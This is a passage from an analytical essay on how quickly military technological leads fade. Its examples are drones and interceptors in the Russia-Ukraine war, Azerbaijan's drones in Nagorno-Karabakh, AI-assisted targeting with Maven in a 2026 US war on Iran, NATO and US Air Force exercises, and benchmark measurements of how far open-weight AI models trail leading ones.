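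But Russia also had more soldiers. Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes, reported that Russia's regular units and fresh North Korean troops were attacking about 10,000 Ukrainians. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 9, 2025* (2025), from the US-based Institute for the Study of War, quotes a Ukrainian soldier who credited the Russian advance south of Sudzha to the North Koreans as well as to "massive" use of fibre-optic drones. Ukraine had lost more than half of the land it once held in Kursk before Rubicon's February attacks.

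Relying on a single supply route would have left Ukrainian troops in Kursk vulnerable to almost any weapon. OSW's *Collapse of Ukrainian defences in Kursk region. Day 1112 of the war* (2025) explains the defeat without mentioning fibre-optic drones. It reports that Russian fire had covered the road since the start of March, and that Russia had destroyed river bridges near Sudzha, which forced the retreating troops to abandon heavy equipment. On 8 March, Russian soldiers also reportedly entered the Ukrainian rear through a disused gas pipe.

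The United States also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in early March. That cannot have started the collapse, because Russia had already broken through north-west of Sudzha and brought the road under fire. OSW leaves open whether it sped up the collapse.

Some of the drone attacks came too late to have caused the retreat. According to NZ Herald, a Russian glide bomb hit a bridge on 9 March, and fibre-optic drones overwhelmed the area three days later, after Ukraine's defences had given way. Sutea's evidence that Russia concentrated these drones in Kursk relies on videos chosen by Russian war bloggers. The fibre-optic cable keeps the drone's video clear until impact, so bloggers may find it easier to publish successful strikes by these drones than by radio-controlled ones.

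The drones probably hastened the withdrawal and increased Ukraine's losses. They are unlikely to have forced it on their own, since Russia had used them in Kursk for six months before the collapse. Ukraine's position might well have failed without them, but a smaller force can hold out longer if its supply trucks get through.

On a small scale, Kursk supports the breakthrough argument. Ukraine lost its foothold there in the seventh month after Russia introduced the new drones in numbers, and began to match them after about ten months. Its own drones arrived too late to save Sudzha and the land that Kyiv had hoped to trade in peace talks. But both armies remained intact, and the war went on.

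### Why local gains have stayed local

Russia used similar methods in eastern Ukraine. In *Russia's quest to intensify the theater wide battlefield air interdiction campaign*, ISW assessed that months of attacks on roads and supplies with fibre-optic drones, glide bombs and longer-range drones likely enabled Russian advances towards Pokrovsk and later near Huliaipole. The attacks opened gaps between Ukrainian positions, and small groups of Russian soldiers slipped through them.

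The danger reached so far behind the front that from 16 July 2025 Ukraine banned civilians from stretches of a highway that runs 25–54 kilometres from the fighting, according to ISW's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects*. Russia occupied 31–34% more territory in 2025 than in 2024, an increase Euromaidan Press attributes to the infiltration tactics.

None of this produced a rapid advance deep into Ukraine. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes attackers who advance faster than their supplies can follow, lose momentum and give the defender time to rebuild its line. The Snake Island Institute, which studies Ukrainian defence technology, reports that vehicles usually stay near the front for only minutes, and that fibre-optic drones have shortened that time further.

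Drones help an attacker cut off a position, but they also slow the attacker's next move because the defender has drones too. In the terms of the window test, the exploitation time for any target larger than a town has grown. A ten-month advantage may be long enough to take Sudzha but much too short to take Kyiv.

The lead has since passed to Ukraine. According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's defence minister claimed that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026, when Russia gained 141 square kilometres. That would be about 250 casualties per square kilometre. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, attributes the change partly to Ukraine's progress with battlefield drones and partly to better ways of stopping infiltration. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* says that Russia has been unable to respond quickly, "at least temporarily".

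### AI guidance for the last stretch

Last-mile autonomy, in which software steers a drone through its final seconds of flight, is another way to counter jamming. Kirichenko writes that AI guidance has raised the accuracy of FPV drones from 30–50% to about 80%, and that a basic version adds as little as $25 to a drone's price.

He doesn't give a source for the 80%, and the best-trained crews may have received the software first. If the figure is right, each drone hits 1.6 to 2.7 times as often as before. Under the square law, an opponent without AI guidance would need 26–63% more drones to make up the difference. Ukraine planned to double its supply of drones between 2025 and 2026, so an opponent with similar factories could build that many more within a year.

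Early versions often worked poorly. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own kits reached the front in large numbers in 2024 and quickly failed. A side could therefore have had the idea and fitted the parts to thousands of drones without yet having a useful weapon.

Neither army has had the technology to itself for long, as Russia's self-targeting drone at Zaporizhzhia showed. In 2026, Ukraine made more AI-guided strikes, but it also more than doubled its monthly drone hits and greatly expanded its interceptor fleet, so it is hard to say how much of its improvement at the front came from AI guidance.

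One Ukrainian operation used AI in an attack with lasting effects. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia, launched them near several airfields and used AI targeting to help strike parked bombers at their weakest points. Kirichenko repeats the Ukrainian claim that the raid damaged 34% of Russia's long-range bombers and cost Russia $7 billion, though American officials estimated that far fewer aircraft were damaged.

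Russia no longer builds some of those aircraft, so it could not reverse the loss by learning how the attack worked. Smuggling and surprise contributed more to the result than the software did. The raid took one day, which shows how quickly an advantage can be exploited when the target is a few dozen irreplaceable machines. It did not stop Russia from bombing Ukraine or fighting on the ground.

### Interceptors and jet-powered drones

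The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers and launches at cities and power stations. Shooting it down with missiles is expensive, so Ukraine developed small, fast interceptor drones that chase it. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine proved these interceptors in combat in 2025 and that they began to work at scale in 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March, and the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May.

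Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The share of drones that got through roughly halved. Ukraine's defence ministry credited both new air defence systems and improvements to older ones, so the interceptors account for only part of the change.

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened. In the autumn, Ukraine's General Staff said its forces had stopped nearly 60% of Geran-4 jet drones over three months, compared with about 95% of conventional Shaheds earlier, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. By those figures, a jet drone was about eight times as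 likely to get through as a conventional Shahed had been.

Ukraine has since reversed much of the fall in its interception rate. By late October, some air defence units reported interception rates of around 80%, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that between 22 and 28 November, Ukraine destroyed 871 of 1,126 jet drones, or 77%, and stopped 91% of other types.

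Russia's lead had shrunk by then but had not disappeared. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counted 255 jet drones that Ukraine failed to shoot down that week, compared with roughly 70 other drones. Jet drones made up nearly 60% of launches but almost 80% of the drones that got past the defences. The newer Geran-5 flies even higher and faster, and the General Staff gave no interception rate for it.

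Harasym and colleagues blame part of the delay on Ukraine's political and military leaders, who they say failed to anticipate the jets. They argue that a side should prepare its next countermeasure while the current one still works. Ukraine had to use fighter aircraft against the jets while it tested faster interceptors, so its improved figures don't mean that it has found an equally cheap way to stop them.

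The jets have mostly affected cities and the power supply, but interceptors also matter at the front, where they target reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones between the start of 2026 and 22 October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Nearly 248,000 were fixed-wing aircraft and just over 35,000 were Shahed types.

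The Ukrainian analyst Mykola Beleskov argues that these losses make it harder for Russia to direct its fire and prepare attacks, according to Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026). He considers interceptors one reason Russia captured much less territory in 2026, but doesn't claim they were decisive. If he is right, Ukraine used cheap new drones to hold ground, while Russia had used its own to take ground in Kursk.

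### Why both sides adapt so quickly

Many Ukrainian drones use commercial components and open-source software, so engineers can change a design without waiting for a specialised military supplier. Russia can get the same parts. They can also run short, as optical fibre did. Its price had risen by 650% by March 2026 as drone makers and AI companies competed for cable, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly*.

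Rivals also learn faster by studying captured equipment. Russia and Ukraine fire so many drones at each other that some always come down intact, so neither side can use a weapon daily and keep it secret for long.

Soldiers also talk directly to the people who make their drones. Molloy reports in a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre that Ukraine had seven drone makers producing about 5,000 aircraft in 2022 and more than 500 firms by 2025. Her figure of 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025 is more than double OSW's FPV forecast, which gave 4.5 million as the total for drones of all types. Either figure implies a very large new industry. Units record their hits on video in a shared system called DELTA, where officials can see which designs work and order more of them.

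The Excalibur shell shows how adaptation slows without that contact. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that bureaucracy complicated urgent changes to American weapons, and that Washington did not respond to their feedback on the shell. A senior American defence official rejected the complaint and said that some fixes had arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Rob Lee thought Western manufacturers lacked the urgency of Russian ones.

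Both armies have also had years to practise. Kirichenko describes a Ukrainian system that had collected two million hours of battlefield video, which its developers use to train AI. Soldiers who have been through several rounds of jamming know what to report and whom to call, unlike those in an army caught unprepared at the start of a war.

### How closely this resembles automated war

Ukraine's front line is "increasingly held by machines" (Livingstone, 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*), partly because the army is short of soldiers. But people still repair and resupply those machines, and fly or supervise most of them. The drone pilots Kirichenko interviewed wanted a person to identify every target. Either side could field a new drone faster if it no longer had to train pilots.

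The two sides are also closely matched in much of this technology. Each can usually understand the other's new weapons and has the factories to produce countermeasures. This tends to keep leads short, so the cycles in Ukraine are a poor guide to a war in which one side has far better engineers or has kept a new system hidden.

Most of the figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to publicise its successes and, when it wants help, its problems. Russian losses from Ukrainian innovations are harder to check, and there is no comparable series of figures for how well Russian defences have recovered. Videos of drone strikes confirm hits but don't show how many drones failed first.

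Outside suppliers have affected how long several advantages lasted. Russia gets components and raw materials for its drones from China, and Ukraine relies on American weapons, intelligence and satellite links. In November 2026, new restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service run by the American company SpaceX, disrupted helicopter crews and interceptor units that were hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska. Ukraine lost the use of those interceptors because of a supplier's decision, without Russia having to copy or counter them.

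## One-sided wars and exercises against unprepared forces

Russia and Ukraine have both had time to counter each other's new weapons. In other recent wars, a strong attacker has faced an opponent that could not adapt in time or match the attacker's technology. If a technical lead can win a war quickly, it should do so in wars like these.

### Forty-four days in Nagorno-Karabakh

The region of Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to Azerbaijan under international law, but Armenian forces won control of most of it, and of land around it, in a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and fought until 10 November, when Russia brokered a truce under which Armenia gave up much of the territory. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest in about a day, and nearly all the region's Armenians fled. The 2020 victory was decisive in the sense used here, because Armenia had almost three years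 between the two attacks to study its defeat and buy better weapons, but regained nothing.

Azerbaijan mainly used two kinds of drone. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 circles for hours, films the ground and fires small guided weapons at targets up to eight kilometres away. The Israeli Harop is a loitering munition, which searches for a target and then dives into it. European Security & Defence (2021) called the conflict the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". People flew the TB2s by remote control, so the war is better evidence about drones than about AI.

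In *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, Hecht (2022) checked such claims against photographs and videos of destroyed Armenian equipment. Drones had certainly destroyed 563 items, or 75% of the equipment shown. Artillery made up 38% of these, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22%. Most strikes hit guns, reserves and supplies behind the front rather than troops on it.

That is about 13 items a day over 44 days, or 22 if drones also caused three-quarters of all the destruction that Azerbaijan's president claimed. Azerbaijan released footage only of its hits, so nobody outside its forces knows how many attacks failed.

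Even with its drones, Azerbaijan had to fight a hard ground war. At least 2,900 of its soldiers died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing. Its first ground attacks failed, and it lost several more engagements after it broke through. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have done so well without drones, but that drones alone came nowhere near winning the war.

### Why Armenia could not respond in time

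Most of Armenia's air defences were obsolete Soviet systems. According to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, Azerbaijan's TB2 drones flew too high for them. Armenia also had longer-range missiles, but these were designed to find larger, faster aircraft and in effect could not detect the drones. The modern Tor system could shoot down a TB2, but Armenia apparently had only six. An Azerbaijani drone watched one Tor from a safe distance until the crew folded its antenna and drove it into a garage, which several suicide drones then hit.

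Armenia had some warning, since Azerbaijan had used Israeli suicide drones in skirmishes from 2016. But after a clash in July 2020, an Armenian general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen of them within days. Hecht suggests this apparent success made the Armenians complacent. They had not yet faced the TB2, which Azerbaijan may have bought as late as June.

If so, Azerbaijan took about three months to field the TB2. It could move that fast because it bought a finished weapon that Turkey had already used in Syria and Libya. Armenia would have needed to neutralise the TB2 within about five months of the purchase to affect even the last days of the war. Its quickest countermeasure was a Russian jamming system, which disrupted Azerbaijani drones for only four days. Its Buk and Tor missiles probably shot down a few drones, but they arrived late and in small numbers.

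A better defence would have required many more mobile launchers, trained crews, and ground units that had practised moving under their cover. No one has measured how long Armenia would have needed to build this, but many months is a cautious guess. Even Ukraine took roughly a year to go from its first successful interceptor drones to large-scale use. In *Military lessons of Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (2020), the analyst Michael Kofman observed that drones were spreading much faster than defences tailored to them.

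Some armies recover within days rather than months. When Turkish drones supported a rebel offensive in Syria, they at first surprised and shook the government's forces. By Hecht's account, those forces recovered within 24 to 48 hours, stopped the rebels and retook all the lost ground, without any new air defence technology. The rebels could not exploit their brief advantage, whereas Azerbaijan had a large army that kept attacking despite heavy losses.

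### Other reasons Azerbaijan won

Turan, an Azerbaijani news agency, says the victory is also commonly attributed to Azerbaijan's larger, better-equipped army and to advice from experienced Turkish officers. European Security & Defence adds that Turkey's stance discouraged Russia from intervening for Armenia, and finds the victory unsurprising given the balance of forces. That is hard to reconcile with the magazine's claim that unmanned weapons decided the war, unless the drones mainly sped up an expected victory.

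Size and money do not fully explain the outcome either. Azerbaijan also had more troops and better equipment in the first war, including an air force when Armenia had almost none, but it lost. Between the wars, it used its oil and gas revenue to build a different army. The effect of the drones is no easier to separate from the rest of that effort than the effect of the Prussian rifle is from that of the Prussian railways.

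Hecht thinks a competent air force with ordinary crewed aircraft would have done at least as well. If he is right, the breakthrough was largely that drones gave Azerbaijan some of the benefits of an air force it could not afford. That does not weaken the case that a short lead can be enough to win, because Armenia could not close the gap in its defences during the 44-day war, and Azerbaijan wanted a nearby region rather than the whole country.

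### How Maven sped up targeting in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April and is the best-documented use of AI-assisted targeting by a force with control of the air.

The main software was the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed under the Pentagon's Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and an analyst checks the labels. Maven then compares available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses one and orders the attack, and the same screen shows the result. Analysts used to move information by hand between eight or nine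 systems. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said they had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Since late 2024 Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that lets staff ask questions in ordinary language and helps them find patterns among thousands of detections.

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up targeting are large. An anonymous official said image recognition increased the speed tenfold and language models a further fivefold, for a fiftyfold gain in total. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reports the same gain, from fewer than 100 targets a day before AI to 5,000 after language models were added. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

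Palantir's chief technology officer went further, saying that 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 but one person two weeks in 2026, which would cut the labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300. Palantir sells the system, and CSIS drew partly on the company's unpublished documents. According to Al-Monitor (2026), neither Palantir nor the Pentagon would comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

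American forces hit far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and then 300 to 500 a day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If Maven could process 5,000 a day, the campaign used about 7% of that capacity. Aircraft, munitions, commanders' approval or the supply of worthwhile targets must have limited the number of strikes, so software ten times faster would not have allowed more.

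The first day also showed the danger of acting quickly on bad data. An American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and Klare considers it unclear whether AI played a part. Attacking 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets earlier, but that pace leaves little time to check whether a map is out of date.

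### What the strikes achieved

*Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report from mid-June, compared President Donald Trump's aims with the results. This table adds estimates of Iran's missile stocks from November.

| American aim | Effect of the war | What Iran kept |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy its missiles | After a month, a third destroyed and another third probably destroyed, damaged or buried | 1,500–2,500 ballistic missiles |
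| Break its conventional forces | 161 naval ships destroyed, 82% of air defences out of action, no air force flights | Enough small boats, mines and drones to close the Strait of Hormuz |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | No significant change | Ability to build one in under a year, as before the war |
| Stop it arming allied groups | Less able to deliver advanced weapons | No willingness to stop |
| Replace its rulers | Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei killed on the first day | A government under his son Mojtaba |

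According to the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva, American agencies have low confidence in the missile figure because they cannot see how many missiles are in underground stores or ready to fire. Centrum.cz's *Trump tvrdí, že zničil íránskou armádu* ("Trump claims he destroyed Iran's army") cites a Bloomberg estimate that Iran is building about 50 missiles a month, or about 600 a year, which is half its pre-war rate.

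American forces won nearly all the direct fighting, but Trump had demanded "unconditional surrender" and did not get it. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil and gas. In late August, AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) described the conflict as still having no way out, despite Trump's repeated claims of victory.

There is no public evidence that Iran copied Maven or blinded it, but Iran had prepared to survive without doing either. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces this preparation to the mosaic defence, a doctrine that Iran's Revolutionary Guard adopted in 2005. Local commanders were to keep fighting if an attack killed the leadership, as the first American and Israeli strikes did. Iran then made the war more damaging by attacking shipping and its Gulf neighbours. Finding targets faster did not help Washington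 much because the government it wanted to break could survive losing them.

Under the window test, the United States may have had all the time it wanted. But if an air campaign cannot bring down a government, the exploitation time for that aim is infinite, and no lead is long enough. In 2003, the United States took Baghdad in three weeks, despite much slower targeting, because it sent an army. Capturing the city removed the government, though it did not bring peace to Iraq.

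The war does not prove that AI-assisted air power must fail, since the United States also planned badly. Two officials told NBC News that the United States could probably have kept the strait open by positioning ships there beforehand. A leader with the same software and a better plan might have achieved more.

### Neither side's victory

Shuker and Milburn's claim in July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace now looks premature. According to Lebanon24's summary of a report by the Soufan Center, a research group, an American naval mission had restored oil traffic through Hormuz to about 80% of its pre-war level by November, while an American blockade kept Iran from exporting as it had before.

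Iran has not given in either. British monitors recorded 31 attacks on shipping in and around the strait in October. The New Indian Express' *The war that has not been won by anyone* notes that international inspectors still cannot account for uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, of which it held 440.9 kg before the attacks of June 2025. A body of senior Iranian clerics has urged Iran to consider leaving the treaty that bars it from building nuclear weapons. If Iran built one, the war would have hastened what Trump most wanted to prevent.

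Iran's strikes have also become more accurate. Arutz Sheva credits better intelligence, help from Russia and other partners, and closer coordination between missiles and drones. As the war goes on, it increasingly resembles the war in Ukraine, in which both sides learn.

### Scharre's case that the field is levelling

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Paul Scharre uses the war with Iran to argue that American technological dominance is ending. He contrasts older American leads in stealth and precision weapons with drones and AI, where he thinks the United States cannot gain a lasting advantage. During the 39 days of the main campaign, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven service members.

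One of the aircraft was an E-3 Sentry, a flying radar station worth $300 million. The United States has 15 left, and a replacement is years away. American forces also used about half their Patriot missiles and 50–80% of their THAAD interceptors. A Patriot costs about $4 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000, perhaps as little as $7,000. The defender may therefore have paid between 114 and 571 times as much per shot as the attacker.

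Scharre makes a similar argument about AI. Chinese companies trail American ones by only a few months, he writes, and soon every army will have tools like those the United States used to plan strikes in Iran. Armed forces take longer than a few months to adopt a new model, so rivals can catch up before the first country to develop one has put it to use. Scharre concludes that the advantage belongs to whoever adopts a technology first, and that inventing it matters less.

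Against Iran, though, the United States was able to use its lead in AI before its enemy caught up. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and American forces used it in a major war 15 months later. Iran is not known to have had anything comparable at the time. Scharre's conclusion fits a war between the United States and China much better. The American lead also proved fragile. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that it had depended on a single AI company.

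Cheap weapons let Iran survive and hit back in the Gulf, which was enough to deny its enemy a victory. "Levelling" is still too strong a word, because the two sides remained far from equal. Iran lost its air force and most of its navy, and the United States lost neither. Some of the cheap weapons were also old, since navies have used mines and small attack boats for more than a century.

The imbalance in cost may not last either. Scharre mentions an interceptor drone called Merops that costs around $15,000, which is less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed but about twice the lower one. The United States does not yet have enough of these interceptors. If it builds them, Iran's drones will lose much of their economic advantage, as Russia's slower Shaheds did over Ukraine.

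### Ten drone operators against a NATO battle group

NATO forces had a chance to discover this kind of weakness without a war. In May 2025, more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries took part in Hedgehog, an exercise in Estonia. The organisers brought in Ukrainian drone specialists, some of them from the front, to play part of the enemy force.

In one exercise scenario, a battle group of several thousand, including British and Estonian troops, tried to attack. According to a February 2026 account in the Wall Street Journal, its soldiers walked around without concealment and parked tents and armoured vehicles where drones could see them. In mock attacks, a team of about ten Ukrainians destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and hit 30 other targets in roughly half a day. Aivar Hanniotti, an Estonian who led an opposing force of about 100, said his force put two battalions out of action in a day. He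 had fewer drones over the area than an army would face in Ukraine.

The result is striking because the battle group already had the information it needed. NATO officers had watched the war in Ukraine for more than three years, and Ukrainian methods were not secret. Getting thousands of soldiers to hide from drones is much harder than copying a drone.

But hits are easier to score in an exercise than in combat. If the exercise counted all 47 attacks as hits, the 30–50% hit rate of Ukraine's drones without AI guidance would reduce the total to between 14 and 24. That would still be a remarkable result for ten people. Estonian officers had also designed the exercise to find weaknesses by putting units under severe stress, rather than to predict who would win a war.

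The drone team was stopping an attack, which is what drones have done best in Ukraine. The result doesn't show that the ten operators, or even a much larger team, could have taken and held ground. The exercise also ended before the battle group could change its methods. After a real defeat, its survivors would have spread out, covered their vehicles and asked for jammers and shotguns, and some of that takes only days. A larger country could give up ground while it adapted, but a few lost days might matter a great deal to a country as small as Estonia, whose capital is about 200 km from the Russian border.

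### AI against human battle planners

The US Air Force has run tests, under more controlled conditions, of the kind of speed that Maven is meant to provide. The tests are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second and third, in 2025, six companies and an Air Force team supplied software, and military staff worked on the same kinds of problem with and without it.

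| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon and aircraft to each target | Produce a full course of action |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time for AI | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's plans | 3 options | 48% viable |
| AI's plans | 10 options, not all viable | 97% viable from the best tool |

In DASH 2, some of the software's plans failed for simple reasons. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the example of the software choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. The US Air Force judged the software to be about as accurate as people. It also reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem from each company,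 which is far more than a commander could read.

The third experiment used staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. Their tasks included planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. The official results, reported in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, are impressive at first sight. The best tool's plans were twice as likely to be viable as the human ones, and it produced them at least 19 times as fast.

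The comparison favoured the software in several ways, which Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and people forgot material that the computers retained. The company behind the best tool had also rewritten the briefing data so its software could read it easily.

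The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the human teams in general. Comparing the best tool with the best human team would be fairer, but the Air Force did not publish the best team's figure. Weather had caused the software to make errors in July, but the September simulation could not fully include weather, and staff added its effects by hand.

Even software with a perfect score would speed up only part of planning. In the Air Force's model, producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, planning would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7%. Software may eventually handle the other 12 steps, but Ohlund said none of the tools in the experiment was ready for operational use.

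DASH also had no enemy who could respond by jamming the radios, moving the target or closing a strait somewhere else. Evaluators only judged whether each plan was viable. A more useful test would run for several weeks and give the losing side time to change its methods between rounds. It would measure how quickly the advantage faded, which neither DASH nor Hedgehog could do.

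## Measured gaps between leading and following AI models

Researchers measure how long following AI models take to reach the level of the leading ones, and most estimates from 2026 are between three and seven months. These estimates compare models that companies have released, so they show how soon a rival could have similar software, but not how soon its forces could use it. Nobody has timed how quickly a rival army adapts to AI-assisted planning.

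### How researchers measure the lag

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Epoch compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The four-month figure is the average time between those two dates. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

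The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. The researchers recalculated the index many times with different samples of test scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The lag can also be estimated from the difference in scores. The open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so they were about seven months behind at the leaders' pace.

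Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, shows how uncertain these comparisons are. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But its uncertainty range ran from about 148 to 159, and the top of that range is higher than the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi.

Comparisons between countries give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that time was American.

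Stanford University's 2026 AI Index appears to show a much closer race. One of its measures is Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one there by 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast Arena scores rise. The scores also reflect which answers people prefer, and a model that does well on everyday questions can still fail at a long technical task.

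### One Chinese model, several lags

Cyber operations are the closest of the measured tasks to military ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

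The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2 separately. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
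| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber ability had narrowed. DeepSeek's model was further behind. It matched a model released five months earlier on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than one released seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and nobody was defending the networks.

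Later results conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 16 October finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed models by six to seven months on cyber tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that a month later, the Israeli company A Security found that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications. A Security built the applications for the test, so no model could have learned the answers in advance. But it tested no Anthropic models, and it ran each model three times inside its own software, which may have suited some models better than others.

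### Why a lag in months is not a military lead

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A military planner needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also distinguishes these two gaps. They are the same length if both sides improve at a steady pace, but a breakthrough makes their lengths differ.

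Suppose a follower has stayed four months behind the leader, and the leader then makes seven months' normal progress in one day. The lag by Epoch's method is still four months the next day, because the follower still matches the same four-month-old model. But the follower will need 11 months at its old pace to reach the leader's new level. AISI accordingly warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two American models made in April 2026.

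The military value of a gap between models depends on the task. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who needs to reach step 32 may gain nothing from completing the first 11. But both models may be good enough for summarising reports or sorting images. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage depends on speed of deployment, access to operational data and links to command systems.

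A model can also do well on benchmarks without being of much practical use. DeepSeek's R1 scored well, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they say that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

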